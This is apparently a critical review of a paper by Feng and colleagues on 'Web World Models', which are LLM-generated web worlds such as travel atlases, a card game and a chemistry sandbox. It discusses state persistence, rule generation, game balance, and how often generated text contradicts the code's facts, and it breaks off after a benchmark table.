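Models can be replaced quickly. According to Google's release notes, Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October requests for it were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A galaxy that relied on that model to repeat its text would have stayed the same for only eight weeks. Developers can also ask for "gemini-flash-latest", a name that always refers to a recent model, which is convenient for a chatbot. But a world that has to stay the same can't rely on that name, because it was switched to a new model in January and again in May.

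A developer can avoid these changes by downloading and keeping an open-weight model, but the model then takes up storage that the seed was supposed to save. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, enough space for eight million descriptions of two kilobytes each.

### The village that burned down

Suppose that all these difficulties disappear, and the model returns the same text for the same seed forever. The paper's definition of object permanence then causes a problem of its own. In the notation used for the update rules, it is:

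ψₜ = ψₜ₊ₖ if location(t) = location(t + k)

Here ψ is again the model's text, and k is any number of steps. If a visitor is in the same place at two different times, the text must be the same.

The equation contradicts the paper's own update rule when a visitor changes something the text describes. Suppose the desert planet at (12, 5) has a village, and a visitor burns it down. The code records the fire in the physics layer. When the visitor returns an hour later, the equation requires the village's description to match the one from before the fire, with market stalls and children playing. But under the update rule, the model writes its text from the current physics layer, in which the village is a ruin.

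With k = 1, the equation also applies to a visitor who stays in one place. If the houses burned down during the visit, the text would still be cheerful. The refused purchase and the successful one at the fuel depot happened at the same location, so they would also have to get the same description.

The equation works if nothing at a location ever changes. In the Galaxy Travel Atlas, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the facts that the code passes to the model are "immutable", and a visitor chooses planets and reads about them without altering them. The location is therefore enough to determine the text. But Feng and colleagues also want worlds in which agents can "act, remember, and learn". If an agent burned down a village and later found it intact, it would learn that fires have no consequences.

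A better condition would compare the facts that the description depends on:

ψₜ = ψₜ₊ₖ if r(φₜ) = r(φₜ₊ₖ)

In this version, φ is the physics layer and r picks out the relevant facts, such as the location and whether the village is standing. The developer has to choose these facts carefully. If r included the whole physics layer, the village would get a new description every time the visitor spent a credit or the clock moved on. If r left out the fire, the description would still include the market stalls after they had burned. A program that saves its text can do the same by putting the relevant facts in the file name, with one file for "12,5, intact" and another for "12,5, burned". Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 versions of one village, though the model would have to write only the ones that visitors see.

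Even then, the two descriptions may not match. The first might mention a blue bell tower that isn't in the code. When the model later describes the ruins, it receives the fact that the village has burned but nothing about a tower, so it might describe the remains of a lighthouse instead. The program can prevent this by sending the earlier description along with the new facts, but only if it has stored that description.

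### Saving only the changes

The usual remedy in procedurally generated games is to compute the original world from the seed and store only what players have done to it. *No Man's Sky*, for example, generates its planets and saves the bases that players build on them. For the burned village, the saved record could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "12,5": {"village": "burned", "day": 214}
}
```

When the visitor returns, the code computes the hash 648 and gets the original planet, a desert with meteors and an intact village. It then looks up (12, 5) in the saved changes, finds the record of the fire and replaces "intact" with "burned". It does this before asking the model for a description or looking for a saved one. Nobody has changed the planet at (12, 6), so the code finds no record for it and uses it as generated.

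The amount of storage now depends on how many changes visitors make. If 10,000 visitors each change 20 places, and each change takes 100 bytes, the whole record comes to 20 megabytes, no matter how many planets the galaxy has.

The record includes the day of the fire so that the code can work out what happens later without storing it. For example, the code could have a rule that a village is rebuilt 300 days after a fire. It would then need only the current date to decide what a visitor finds. Effects on other places take more work. If the fire raises the price of grain on the neighbouring planet, the code has to save a change there as well, or check for nearby fires whenever it computes a price.

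The developer also has to decide whether all visitors share one list of changes, so that the next visitor finds the ruins, or each visitor has a separate list and therefore a private copy of the galaxy. Separate lists suit training AI agents, because deleting an agent's list resets its world for another attempt.

The model's descriptions can go into the same record. The code can recompute the desert from its coordinates but not a bell tower that the model made up, so it has to save the tower on the first visit, just as it saves the fire.

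Saved changes still depend on the original world staying the same. If the developer changes the 17 in the hash function to 18, the planet at (12, 5) becomes an ocean, but the saved record still describes a burned village there. To prevent this, the developer can save the generator's version number with each record and keep the old code for every place somebody has already visited.

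## What did the researchers build, and what does it show?

Feng and colleagues built seven applications with ordinary web tools. Two are atlases, one of the Earth and one of an invented galaxy. Cosmic Voyager is a tour of the solar system, WWMPedia generates encyclopedia articles, and Bookshelf generates fiction. In the card game AI Spire and the chemistry sandbox AI Alchemy, the language model also generates new cards or reactions that the code then carries out.

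### From a click on Innsbruck to a three-day guide

The Infinite Travel Atlas opens with a globe covered in beacons and an empty panel called the cockpit. When a visitor clicks the beacon for Innsbruck, in the Austrian Alps, it lights up and the panel begins to fill with a travel guide.

The click gives the program a pair of coordinates, roughly 47.3° north and 11.4° east. The code hashes them to get a seed and looks up or works out facts about the place. Feng and colleagues give continent and climate as examples on their project page. The code uses these facts to narrow a list of themes to those that suit the location. A theme sets the guide's mood and the panel's colours. For example, Rio de Janeiro has "coastal-drift" and a blue panel, and Honolulu has "urban-pulse" and a violet one.

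The language model receives the facts, chooses one of the permitted themes and writes the guide. The guide to Innsbruck begins with an overview of the scenery and a section on why the trip feels special. It then gives three days of suggestions, with separate cards for morning, afternoon and evening. After these, it covers sights not to miss, food, culture, practical tips and safety advice. The code lays out the guide in the visitor's browser.

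The hash determines less in the atlas than in the invented galaxy, where it can make a planet a desert or an ocean. Real places such as Innsbruck already have climates. A good hash function gives neighbouring points unrelated numbers, so an atlas that took its climates from the hash could put a desert next to a glacier. The code therefore needs real geographical data or rules as well as a seed.

Continent and climate also give the language model little information about a particular city. Feng and colleagues don't describe any search for current information in this atlas, so the restaurants, museums and safety advice have to come mostly from what the model learned in training. As a result, the guide may recommend a restaurant that has since closed.

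A developer can add a theme to the list without retraining the model. Feng and colleagues write that such a change "immediately reshapes the laws of the world", but in this case it changes the tone and appearance of a travel guide.

The beacons help the atlas stay the same between visits. Each beacon has a stable identifier, so everyone who clicks on it sends the same input and should see the same facts. If visitors could click anywhere, a click one pixel away would produce slightly different coordinates, a different seed and possibly a different guide to the same town.

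The guide's text is less certain to stay the same between visits. Feng and colleagues describe a "persistent experience without backend storage", so the system has to regenerate the text from a seed, and a seed can't guarantee identical text from a hosted model. Someone who booked a table for the second evening might open the guide a week later and find a different plan for that evening.

### A made-up galaxy and the real planets

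The Galaxy Travel Atlas isn't based on real geography, so its code can generate everything on the map. The code uses noise functions, which produce irregular but repeatable patterns, to place the planets and the "star lanes" that connect them. It also gives each planet an identifier, a sector, a physical type and a risk level. The language model adds the mission brief.

The briefs share a fixed layout, but their content varies considerably. Yaka Outpost is an ocean world, and Arda Spire is a colony at a ringed gas giant. Halo Corridor Anchor is not a planet, but the program can present it the same way because its brief fills the same fields.

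Visitors can also set how densely planets fill the map. This setting changes what the generator produces, so a returning visitor needs the same galaxy and the same density to see the same map.

In Cosmic Voyager, a visitor can view the solar system from orbit, fly a ship through it, or land and walk around. The code controls movement and draws the Sun, the major planets and their main moons in three dimensions. It shrinks distances to make travel practical and moves the planets at preset speeds. When the visitor walks on Mars, the program rotates the planet under their feet.

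Gemini generates a short description of whatever the visitor has selected, such as Jupiter. It also generates the "Cosmic Guide", a line of narration at the bottom of the screen that refers to the current view and changes every 30 seconds.

In Cosmic Voyager, the planets persist, but the narration is meant to be temporary. Changing the narration is reasonable for a tour guide, since repeating the same sentence would be tiresome. However, it doesn't fit the paper's definition of object permanence, which requires the text to stay the same as long as the visitor stays in the same place.

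It also calls the model often. One update every 30 seconds comes to 120 requests an hour, so a class of 30 pupils with a computer each would make 3,600 requests in an hour-long lesson. The Galaxy Travel Atlas calls the model only when somebody opens a planet that has no saved brief.

The paper is not always clear about what the code produces and what the language model produces. According to one caption, a language model generates the rocks and small mountains on a planet's surface, but the system diagram lists procedurally generated scenery as part of the 3D engine. If a language model shapes the ground, it helps write the physics layer, because the ground affects where a visitor can walk.

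### Articles from the live web

WWMPedia writes an article on a question or topic that the user enters. For "Superconductor", the program searches the web, opens some of the pages it finds and extracts passages from them. The language model uses these passages to plan an outline and write an article with references to the sources. Code then puts the article into a fixed layout with a title, a table of contents, sections and a list of references. The page is labeled "LLM generated" and shows the time of writing, and an "explain more" button lets the reader request a longer version of any section.

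Feng and colleagues compare WWMPedia with Wikipedia and with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, by showing each one's page on superconductors. They say WWMPedia's advantage is that readers can ask for anything, while Grokipedia readers have to choose from existing articles. They did not check which of the three articles was the most accurate, or whether WWMPedia's references supported its sentences.

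WWMPedia is an awkward example of a Web World Model because its world is the web, which nobody on the project controls. The action is a search, and its result depends on what other people have published and how the search engine ranks it that day. The code that arranges the page is deterministic, as the paper's first update rule requires, but the evidence it passes to the model can change when the same search is repeated.

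Suppose a laboratory announces a record-breaking superconductor in March and two others fail to reproduce it in April. An article written in March might report the record, and one written in May might report the failures. Readers would want the article to reflect the new results, but a reader who had cited the March version would also want to find it again. The program would need to save that version, and Feng and colleagues don't describe a way to do this.

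### Novels written a page at a time

A Bookshelf reader first chooses two sets of tags. Interface style tags set the typeface, spacing and colours, which the code can apply without the model. Literary tags set the genre, tone and pace. The model then suggests matching books, each with a title, tagline and short blurb. The reader opens one and starts turning pages.

The model writes every page after the reader chooses the book. At each turn, the program sends the model the literary tags, a short stretch of recent text and a compact record of the story so far. The model then continues the story, and the code determines which fields of the record to carry forward.

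Feng and colleagues found it useful to keep this record small, and concluded that writing a long story this way is "mostly a *state management* problem". With a small record, page 400 need not require a longer prompt than page 4, but the model can lose anything outside the record and the recent text. If a character hides a letter under a floorboard on page 3, the model can have someone find it there on page 40 only if the record still mentions the letter and the floorboard. Otherwise the model may place the letter in a desk or never mention it again.

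The record includes the plot threads that are still open, and Feng and colleagues credit the code with preserving them. But ordinary code can't recognize that a hidden letter matters to a story, so a language model presumably has to make that judgement and fill in the field. The code only preserves what the model enters, so if the model misses the letter, the record won't include it.

### What persists in each demonstration

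Feng and colleagues present hashing locations as one of the design's main ideas, but they describe it only for the two atlases.

| Demonstration | The code's part | The model's part | Location hashing described? | What a returning visitor finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite Travel Atlas | Globe, beacons, facts about places, permitted themes | Choice of theme, travel guide | Yes | The same beacon and facts; the guide may change |
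| Galaxy Travel Atlas | Map, star lanes, planet types and risks | Mission briefs | Yes | The same planet, and the same brief while its file exists |
| AI Spire | Fights, health, energy, decks | New cards, relics and shop stock | No | No saved games described |
| AI Alchemy | Movement of particles, limits on reactions | New materials and reactions | No | Reactions are cached, but the paper doesn't say for how long |
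| Cosmic Voyager | Solar system, flight, walking | Descriptions and narration | No | The same planets with new narration |
| WWMPedia | Search, retrieval, page layout | Outline, article, references | No | A new article, if the page has to be written again |
| Bookshelf | Page length, appearance, carried story record | Book suggestions and prose | No | No saving between visits described |

Most of these applications have little use for location hashing. A novel has no coordinates, and a developer could enter a solar system's eight planets by hand. In all seven, code supplies a structure and a language model fills it in. That idea is broader and more familiar than an infinite world computed from coordinates, and it could also describe an online shop that uses a language model to write its product descriptions.

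### What the paper calls an agent

In the descriptions of both atlases, "agent" refers to the part of the program that gets the text written, rather than to a language agent exploring the galaxy. The design is nonetheless meant for language agents.

Feng and colleagues describe the galaxy's agents as "stateless transformation pipelines". A pipeline sends the seed and the facts about Velis Minor Node to the language model and returns a mission brief as JSON. "Stateless" means that it keeps nothing afterwards, so when the visitor clicks on Threx Drift Node, it starts again without any data from Velis Minor. It has no goal of its own and doesn't choose where to go. Feng and colleagues also call the pipeline an agent when the developer has not connected a language model and it fills the brief from templates.

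The researchers say this arrangement puts reliable engineering ahead of "autonomous reasoning", and that the agent's intelligence stays inside "a safe, verifiable sandbox", where it can't alter the galaxy's rules. That is true, but the agent here is a text generator that fills in a few fields. A developer can't infer from this what would happen if a capable language agent explored the galaxy and tried to exploit mistakes in the code.

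WWMPedia's agent is closer to what "agent" usually means, because it chooses which web pages to open and sees only what it retrieves. But it does this to produce an article for a human reader, who doesn't see the process.

In the demonstrations, human visitors use a browser to spin a globe, move a slider, fly a ship and turn pages. A language agent could probably use some of these applications, but the paper has no example of one doing so. According to the introduction, the design can host "single-user or multi-agent" worlds, but the demonstrations show one person at a time. Shared tours appear only as a possible extension in the description of Cosmic Voyager.

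### What screenshots can establish

The paper's evidence consists of screenshots, diagrams and written descriptions. Its appendix contains 23 screenshots, ten from each atlas and three from Cosmic Voyager. Feng and colleagues did not count errors, train agents, ask users what they thought, report costs or response times, or compare any of the applications with a version built another way.

The seven demonstrations show that the design works for maps, games, reference articles and fiction. A small team built them with standard web tools and, in several cases, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. Another developer could learn a lot from them about which facts to keep in code. They provide less evidence that other people would find the design easy to use, because the team that invented it also built all the examples.

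Some of the paper's conclusions go further. Feng and colleagues write that their observations of the Travel Atlas confirm that it "maintains thematic consistency across diverse locations", but the screenshots cover only five cities. If one guide in five had a serious error, there would still be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five guides picked at random had none, so five good guides are weak evidence that the atlas is reliable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one guide in 20 has an error, a tester would need 59 random guides without a single mistake. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the five cities, and authors tend to print examples that worked.

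The claim of object permanence has even less support, because none of the screenshots shows the same place on two visits. This matters little for the galaxy's map, which the code can recompute exactly, but a second screenshot of the Innsbruck guide, taken a week later, would have been informative.

Researchers working on similar systems have shown that the missing measurements are practical to make. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses a text adventure that divides the work in almost the same way. A deterministic engine changes the world, and a language model describes each change. The model may add descriptive detail, but no fact that the player could act on. A scanner checks the text of each game and flags every breach of this rule. A similar scanner for the galaxy could compare each mission brief with the planet's type and level of risk.

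*CriticaLLM* (2026) is a language-model game master for tabletop role-playing games. It stores notes about past events on the squares of a map and gives them back to the model when a player comes near. *CriticaLLM* asked players to rate the game, including how attached they felt to the characters or the world. The percentages for that question are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine players. Even nine people's opinions of Bookshelf would be better evidence of whether its novels are worth reading than a screenshot of a page.

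Long stories need a tougher test, because a mistake may appear only after many turns. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for consistency in interactive stories, a language model acts as a deliberately difficult player. It accuses suspects too early, misuses objects and tries to enter places before the story allows it. A Bookshelf reader can disrupt the story much less by turning pages, but a tester could still add a detail on page 3 and check whether page 40 is consistent with it.

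None of these tests would show that a world is useful to an agent. Chu and colleagues define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables an agent to make. The demonstrations have no score by that standard, and some would be hard to score. An agent in either atlas can choose a destination and read about it, but no choice is better than another unless somebody gives the agent a task. AI Spire is more promising because a player can win or lose a fight, but Feng and colleagues report no results from an agent playing it.

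## Can the language model add new rules without breaking the world?

A mistake by the language model spoils a description in most of the seven demonstrations, but it can break the game in AI Spire and AI Alchemy, where the model also writes some of the mechanics.

### From a typed wish to a playable card

AI Spire resembles *Slay the Spire*, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a series of fights. After a win, the player can take one of three cards the model has just generated, or type a wish for a different one. In one example from the paper, the player wishes for a fireball that burns the enemy badly and also freezes it.

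The program puts the wish into a prompt and sends it to Google's Gemini Flash, along with a schema for the reply. The reply must include effect codes, which are short instructions that the game's code can carry out. A card for this wish might look like this (the name, numbers and exact layout are invented):

```json
{
  "name": "Frostfire Orb",
  "type": "ATTACK",
  "cost": 2,
  "description": "Apply 12 burn. The enemy misses a turn.",
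  "effects": ["burn 12", "freeze 1"]
}
```

The program checks the card against the schema and adds it to the deck. Suppose the player has 3 energy in the next fight and plays the card. The code runs the fight without calling the model. It subtracts 2 energy, adds 12 to the enemy's burn counter for `burn 12`, and then skips the enemy's next turn for `freeze 1`.

The model can use only the effects that a programmer has written. If a player wishes for a card that swaps the two fighters' health and there is no code for swapping, the model has to use something close, such as damage plus healing. With 20 effects, 20 strengths for each and one or two effects per card, there are still 76,400 possible combinations, but a player who has seen all 20 effects will find only new mixtures of them.

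The limit also keeps out cards that make no sense in the game. *Deceptive Game Design?* (2025) describes cards that language models wrote for *Magic: The Gathering*, including one that put a creature token in a player's hand, although the rules allow tokens only on the table. A human designer has to spot such a mistake on a printed card, but a game like AI Spire can prevent it by having no code for that move.

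A developer who wants more variety can give the model a small programming language instead. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) does this in a game called Dungeon Crawl Infinite, where the model writes short scripts for new abilities using 55 functions. The language leaves out features that could make a script crash or run forever, and the paper proves that every finished script will run to its end without an error, though the process that generates the script may never finish. The proof doesn't cover whether an ability is fair, so a script that runs without an error could still kill every enemy in the dungeon.

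### A valid card can still be far too strong

In AI Spire, the checks that Feng and colleagues describe cover a card's type and cost but not the strength of its burn effect. The model sets that strength and is supposed to choose a "reasonable value". A card that costs 0 energy and applies 999 burn would pass these checks and win almost any fight in one move.

The player's request for a huge amount of burn may also lead the model to make the card too strong. If wishing reliably produces a stronger card, players will ignore the three ordinary rewards shown next to the wish box.

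*Pharos Night* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a card game with a similar wish feature and a simple way to keep the cards balanced. For each effect, the model picks one of five levels, such as "low" or "medium", and the code looks up the number the designers chose for that level. If they set the five levels of burn at 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16, no wish can produce a burn above 16. Players must also spend materials they have collected, and better materials make a stronger card. A player who asks for too much gets a powerful card with a severe drawback.

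Thirteen people tried the game and, on average, rated its strategic meaning 4.15 out of 5 but their sense of control only 3.41. Six of them wrote that the game's unpredictability sometimes made them feel less in control. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure whether the cards were balanced.

Limits on single cards don't stop two modest cards from being too strong together. The AI Spire card Echoing Blade deals 7 damage and recovers an attack card from the discard pile. Suppose it takes no energy to play and the player has two copies, one in hand and one in the discard pile. Playing either copy brings back the other, so the player can keep dealing 7 damage until the enemy is dead, however much health it has.

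Such combinations are common in this kind of game. In *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025) labelled all 5,625 ordered pairs of 75 cards from *Slay the Spire*, including each card paired with itself. Playing the cards in the given order made their combined effect stronger than their separate effects in 947 pairs and weaker in 125, so almost one pair in five interacted. The language models they tested were good at recognizing pairs with no interaction but often missed interactions, especially harmful ones. Newer models may well do better, but a developer still shouldn't rely on the model that wrote a card to judge it.

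Playing test fights is a more direct check. AI Spire's fights run entirely in code, so a program could play several hundred with the new card in the player's deck and reject the card if the player almost always wins. The test players needn't be experts. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model agents fought the bosses of *Slay the Spire*. The agents played worse than an average person, but the health they had left after each boss was correlated with how often human players beat that boss.

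### A reaction that nobody wrote

AI Alchemy is a "falling sand" game played on a grid of small cells. At each update, the code moves the particles in the cells by simple rules. Powders fall and pile up, liquids flow, and gases spread. In an ordinary game of this type, the developer also writes a table of reactions, such as water and fire making steam, and any pair missing from the table doesn't react.

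In AI Alchemy, the model fills in the table during play. Suppose a player puts some life next to a fire. When the first two particles collide, the code checks the reaction cache for life and fire, finds nothing, and sends a request to Gemini Flash. The model returns ash as the product, along with the properties that the simulator needs. The simulator restricts values such as a particle's chance of decaying at each update, so that a new material can't immediately run out of control. The code then stores the reaction, and from then on life and fire make ash without another request.

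The stored reaction can lead to others. In the paper's example, the ash reacts with water to make nutrient mud, which makes more life when it touches life. No programmer planned this cycle, and neither did the model, which answered one question at a time.

The step that adds a rule can be written as:

c ~ π(· | a, b), then R ← R ∪ {(a, b) → c}

Here a and b are the two materials, π is again the language model, c is the result it gives, and R is the table of reactions. The model's answer can vary the first time two materials are combined, but after that the code looks up the result in R, so it stays the same. The table is therefore part of the world's state, and a saved game has to include it.

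The number of questions grows faster than the number of materials, because each new material can meet every existing one. Life, fire, water and sand form 6 pairs. Adding ash and nutrient mud brings the total to 15, and 50 materials would form 1,225.

Each question also takes time to answer. In *Real-Time World Crafting*, Drake and Dong (2025) tested a prototype with two modes much like these two games, one for inventing spells and one for inventing materials. On average, the fastest of their four models took 3.4 seconds to reply and the slowest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took 12.2. In 12 seconds, a simulator that updates 30 times a second would run about 360 updates, and thousands of fire and life particles might touch without reacting. AI Alchemy has a list called `pendingResolution`, which presumably stops the program from sending the same question thousands of times.

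Drake and Dong also counted how often the replies were usable. For spells, which recombine parts that a programmer has written, all four models produced valid results at least 96% of the time. New materials were harder, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced valid ones 82% of the time when the prompt contained no example and 100% when it contained one. These figures include replies that the program repaired, for instance by filling in a missing value. When it couldn't repair a spell, the spell failed harmlessly.

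"Valid" here means only that the game could run the result. Drake and Dong used another language model to judge quality, but its judgments of whether a material's rules made logical sense were unreliable. Six people who played the prototype rated it well, and some enjoyed results that didn't match what they had asked for. A "healing moss" that explodes might amuse a player, but such mismatches would be a nuisance in a world meant to teach an agent what its actions do.

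### When one material takes over

Limiting reaction rates slows a bad reaction but may not stop it. Suppose each particle of life has a 5% chance of producing another at each update, and there is always mud within reach. Ten particles become about 10,000 after 142 updates, enough to fill a 100-by-100-cell canvas. At 30 updates a second, that takes less than five seconds.

AI Alchemy has an optional AI Supervisor that monitors how much of each material is on the canvas. If one begins to dominate, the Supervisor can make rain, burn the material or remove it. The survey *AI Native Games* (2026) describes a similar, older system, the AI Director in the zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, which tracks how the players are doing and adjusts the pace.

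The paper's own chain of reactions could make the Supervisor's job hard. If life has taken over and the Supervisor burns some of it, the fire makes ash. Rain turns the ash into nutrient mud, which feeds the remaining life, so two of the three remedies can help bring the problem back. Removing the particles works better, but the reaction stays in the table and the problem can soon return. Stopping it permanently requires changing the rule, and Feng and colleagues don't describe the Supervisor doing that.

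The Supervisor's second task is to disturb the canvas when little is happening. A developer would need to decide when a quiet canvas is a problem and when it is the stable result a player was trying to achieve.

This sort of runaway growth is a risk of letting the model extend the rules. AI Spire's model recombines effects that programmers wrote, so a developer can test each effect in advance, though not every combination. AI Alchemy's model can create a material that didn't exist when the developer last tested the game. Drake and Dong found a similar difference between their two modes. The spells surprised players by combining existing parts in unusual ways, while the materials produced large patterns that were not in any single rule.

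A player can leave a badly designed card out of the deck, but a bad reaction applies to every matching pair of particles on the canvas as soon as the program stores it.

### Two sessions with different chemistry

The reaction cache keeps the rules the same within a session, but two sessions can have different rules. Suppose two players start with the same materials and the model gives them different answers when ash first touches water, as a hosted model may do even with identical prompts. (The example is invented, except for the reactions in session A.)

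| Collision | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Life and fire | Ash | Ash |
| Ash and water | Nutrient mud | Lye |
| The new material and life | More life | Sludge |
| The canvas ten minutes later | Mostly life | Mostly sludge |

Lye is arguably the better answer, since people used to make lye for soap from wood ash and water. Both sessions follow their own rules without error, but a player who learned in session A to grow life with ash would kill it in session B. The difference would also spoil a comparison between two AI agents, since one might score higher only because its ash happened to be fertile. A researcher would have to give both agents the same table at the start and decide in advance what happens if either finds a new pair.

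*Infinite Craft*, a browser game from 2024, avoids the problem by storing answers. Players combine words such as "fire" and "water" to make new ones. Its developer, Neal Agarwal, told PC Gamer that the game called Meta's Llama 2 model whenever somebody tried a new combination. According to *AI Native Games*, the result then stays the same for later play. The game marks a brand-new result as a "First Discovery", which implies that it compares results across all players. Feng and colleagues don't mention a shared cache for players of AI Alchemy.

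### Changing a rule that is already in use

The Decoder objected that the paper doesn't show whether a Web World Model still works when its rules have to change during use. AI Alchemy partly addresses this, because its table of reactions grows while people play. But Feng and colleagues only describe this growth. They don't report how many reactions a session can add before something goes wrong, and all their examples add new rules rather than change existing ones.

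Replacing a rule is harder. Suppose the developer of session A decides that ash and water should make lye instead. The canvas is already full of nutrient mud, which the new rules no longer produce. The developer can leave it there, turn it into lye or start again with an empty canvas. The table still contains the reaction between mud and life. An agent that has spent an hour learning to farm with ash will have the wrong idea of what ash does, and it needs some way to learn that the rule has changed.

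*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* suggests testing such cases by correcting an event in a saved game, or by replacing only the language model, and then checking that the player's completed goals and rewards still agree with the corrected record. The same test would suit AI Alchemy, with the tester correcting a reaction instead of an event.

*State World Models* (2026) avoids this difficulty by fixing the rules before play. An AI coding agent first writes a program that defines the game, and a video model then shows what happens. Something new that appears in the video can become part of the world's state only if it is well formed and compatible with the fixed rules. For example, a burning bridge could be added, but not a new rule about what burns. This approach is safer than AI Alchemy's, but it gives up much of what makes AI Alchemy interesting.

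### What a shared world would need

A game with several players first needs a single shared table of reactions. Suppose Ana and Ben are playing on the same canvas from different computers, and ash touches water for the first time. If each computer queries the model separately, Ana may get nutrient mud and Ben may get lye. One server has to keep the table, send the model one request for each new pair, and give both players the same result.

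The new rule also has to start at the same update for everyone. If Ana's computer receives it at update 500 and Ben's at update 512, the two run under different rules for 12 updates, and their canvases may never match again. The server can prevent this by announcing that the reaction begins at update 600. Alternatively, it can run the whole simulation and send the players only the results. Chance events, such as whether a particle decays, are then also decided once for everyone.

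The server also has to put players' actions in order. If Ana and Ben both reach for the last piece of nutrient mud, it has to number their requests, give the mud to the first and refuse the second. A player with a slow connection will lose more of these races. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* lists such delays as a threat to fair competition, along with generated rewards. For example, a lucky wish could decide the match in a two-player version of AI Spire.

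Some evidence supports keeping the shared facts in code. The survey reports results from MultiWorldBench, which compares generated multiplayer versions of *Minecraft* with one that runs on an ordinary game engine. The engine scored 91.69, and the best generated world scored 21.39. None of the generated worlds scored above 8 for keeping its state. But the engine's rules were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how well code would work if a language model were adding rules while people played.

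The model can become a bottleneck. *Pharos Night* has one human player, but its other characters use a language model, and each one calls it every five seconds while wandering. To avoid overloading the service, Hsu and colleagues allow three requests at a time and queue the rest. With the same limit, if 60 agents in a shared AI Alchemy each found a new reaction at once, and each answer took five seconds, the last agent would wait 100 seconds to learn what it had made. A higher limit would shorten the wait but raise the cost per minute. The developer could also have the model work out likely reactions before the agents arrive, but that would bring back part of the fixed table that AI Alchemy was meant to replace.

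## Can the generated text contradict the rules?

In a Web World Model, the language model's text can misstate the facts in the code but can't change them. Feng and colleagues conclude that their design shows a path toward "hallucination-free worlds" in which agents can act "with structural certainty", but that certainty applies only to the facts in the code. Players and agents often learn those facts from the model's text, so it matters how often the text contradicts them. Researchers have tested several similar systems for such errors.

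### Three ways a description can fail

Suppose a player is in a cellar, and the code holds these facts (the example is invented):

```json
{
  "place": "cellar",
  "door": "locked",
  "objects": ["barrel", "lamp"]
}
```

The language model has to return a `scene`, which is text, and a `light` level, which must be "dark", "dim" or "bright".

| What the model returns | Failure | Does the schema catch it? |
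|---|---|---|
| `light`: "flickering" | Wrong form | Yes |
| `scene`: "Through the open door you see the garden." | Contradicts the state | No |
| `scene`: "A brass key hangs on a nail above the barrel." | Invents a fact | No |

Only the light level is a "structural hallucination" of the kind that typed interfaces eliminate. The other two replies are valid text.

The paper's second update rule offers some protection, because the model's input includes the fact that the door is locked when it writes the scene. This makes an accurate description more likely, but the probability that the model describes the door as open, though it may be tiny, is not zero. Constrained decoding can set a forbidden token's probability to zero, but the developer can't ban the word "open" because the barrel might be open.

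Inventions are harder to define, because the model is supposed to invent details. Cobwebs aren't on the list of objects, but adding them to the scene would usually be harmless. The key is a problem because the player will want to use it. Cobwebs would be a problem too in a game about collecting spider silk.

### How a false description misleads an agent

If an agent reads that a closed door is open and tries to walk through it, the code stops it, so the rules hold. But the agent has wasted a move and now has conflicting evidence. It may decide that there is an invisible obstacle and look for a way around it. A key that exists only in the text could waste even more time. The agent might try "take key", then "take brass key", then "reach for the nail". If the reply is only "You can't do that", the agent can't tell whether it used the wrong words or the key doesn't exist.

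The code blocks only illegal moves, so false text can still lead an agent to make a harmful legal one. Suppose a planet's hazard is acid rain, but its mission brief describes mild air. An agent that believes the brief might land without a protective suit. This breaks no rule, so the code allows it and then correctly subtracts health for the rain.

Sending the agent the JSON facts along with the description would help, as long as the agent knows to trust the JSON when the two disagree. But games often hide facts on purpose. An agent searching a cellar shouldn't receive a list of everything in it, so the description may be its only evidence.

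### A desert theme for Nairobi

Text can also agree with the code and still be wrong about the real world. Feng and colleagues report that a beacon near Nairobi in the Infinite Travel Atlas "correctly triggers" a theme called desert-bloom, but Nairobi is not in a desert.

Nairobi is not in a desert. It lies about 1,800 metres above sea level and has a mild highland climate with two rainy seasons. Deserts are commonly defined as places that get less than 10 inches of rain a year, and Nairobi gets an average of 12.4 inches from October to December alone, according to Weather2Travel's *Nairobi weather by month*. The Kenya Meteorological Department's *Nairobi MAM 2026 Seasonal Forecast* advised residents to avoid flooded areas during the rainy season from March to May 2026.

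The mistake may have started in the code, which uses the climate to narrow the list of themes before the model chooses one. If the atlas worked as Feng and colleagues describe, Nairobi's list included desert-bloom, either because the code had the wrong climate or because it allowed a desert theme in an unsuitable climate. The model would then have picked a permitted theme, so comparing the guide with the stored facts wouldn't reveal the mistake.

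The mismatch is small, since the theme sets only the mood and colours, and the itinerary of outdoor trails and history sounds reasonable for Nairobi. But Feng and colleagues present the theme as evidence that the atlas tailors its guides to their locations, and this example is evidence against that claim.

### How often models contradict the facts in their prompts

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, the August 2026 paper with the deliberately difficult player, measures contradictions directly. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, has 100 story worlds based on film synopses. Each world begins with a ledger of facts, about 17 on average (for example, Tony Stark has not started building any powered armour), and a set of rules about what may happen and when.

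One language model narrates the story, and another plays the difficult player. An auditor, also a language model, checks each of the narrator's replies for conflicts with the ledger, the story rules or the player's action. If a second check confirms a conflict, the game ends. Otherwise, lasting new facts from the reply are added to the ledger, and facts that are no longer true are removed.

The narrator gets the current facts in its prompt, much as the model in a Web World Model gets the state, but it still contradicts them. In the game based on *Alien*, the ledger placed a character named Dallas on the bridge. The narrator put him in a doorway and wrote that he wasn't on the bridge, but never explained how he had moved. In an *Indiana Jones* game, an inflated raft was flat in a later scene, although nothing had happened to it.

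GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, got through 20 turns without a conflict of any kind in 42% of its games. Between 40% and 68% of each model's games ended with a conflict over facts. These percentages hide large differences, because some models lasted much longer than others before making a mistake. Dividing the number of games with a fact conflict by the total number of turns gives an approximate rate per reply:

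| Narrator | Games with a fact conflict | Average turns per game | Fact conflicts per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 32.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 24.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 15.9 | 3.5 |
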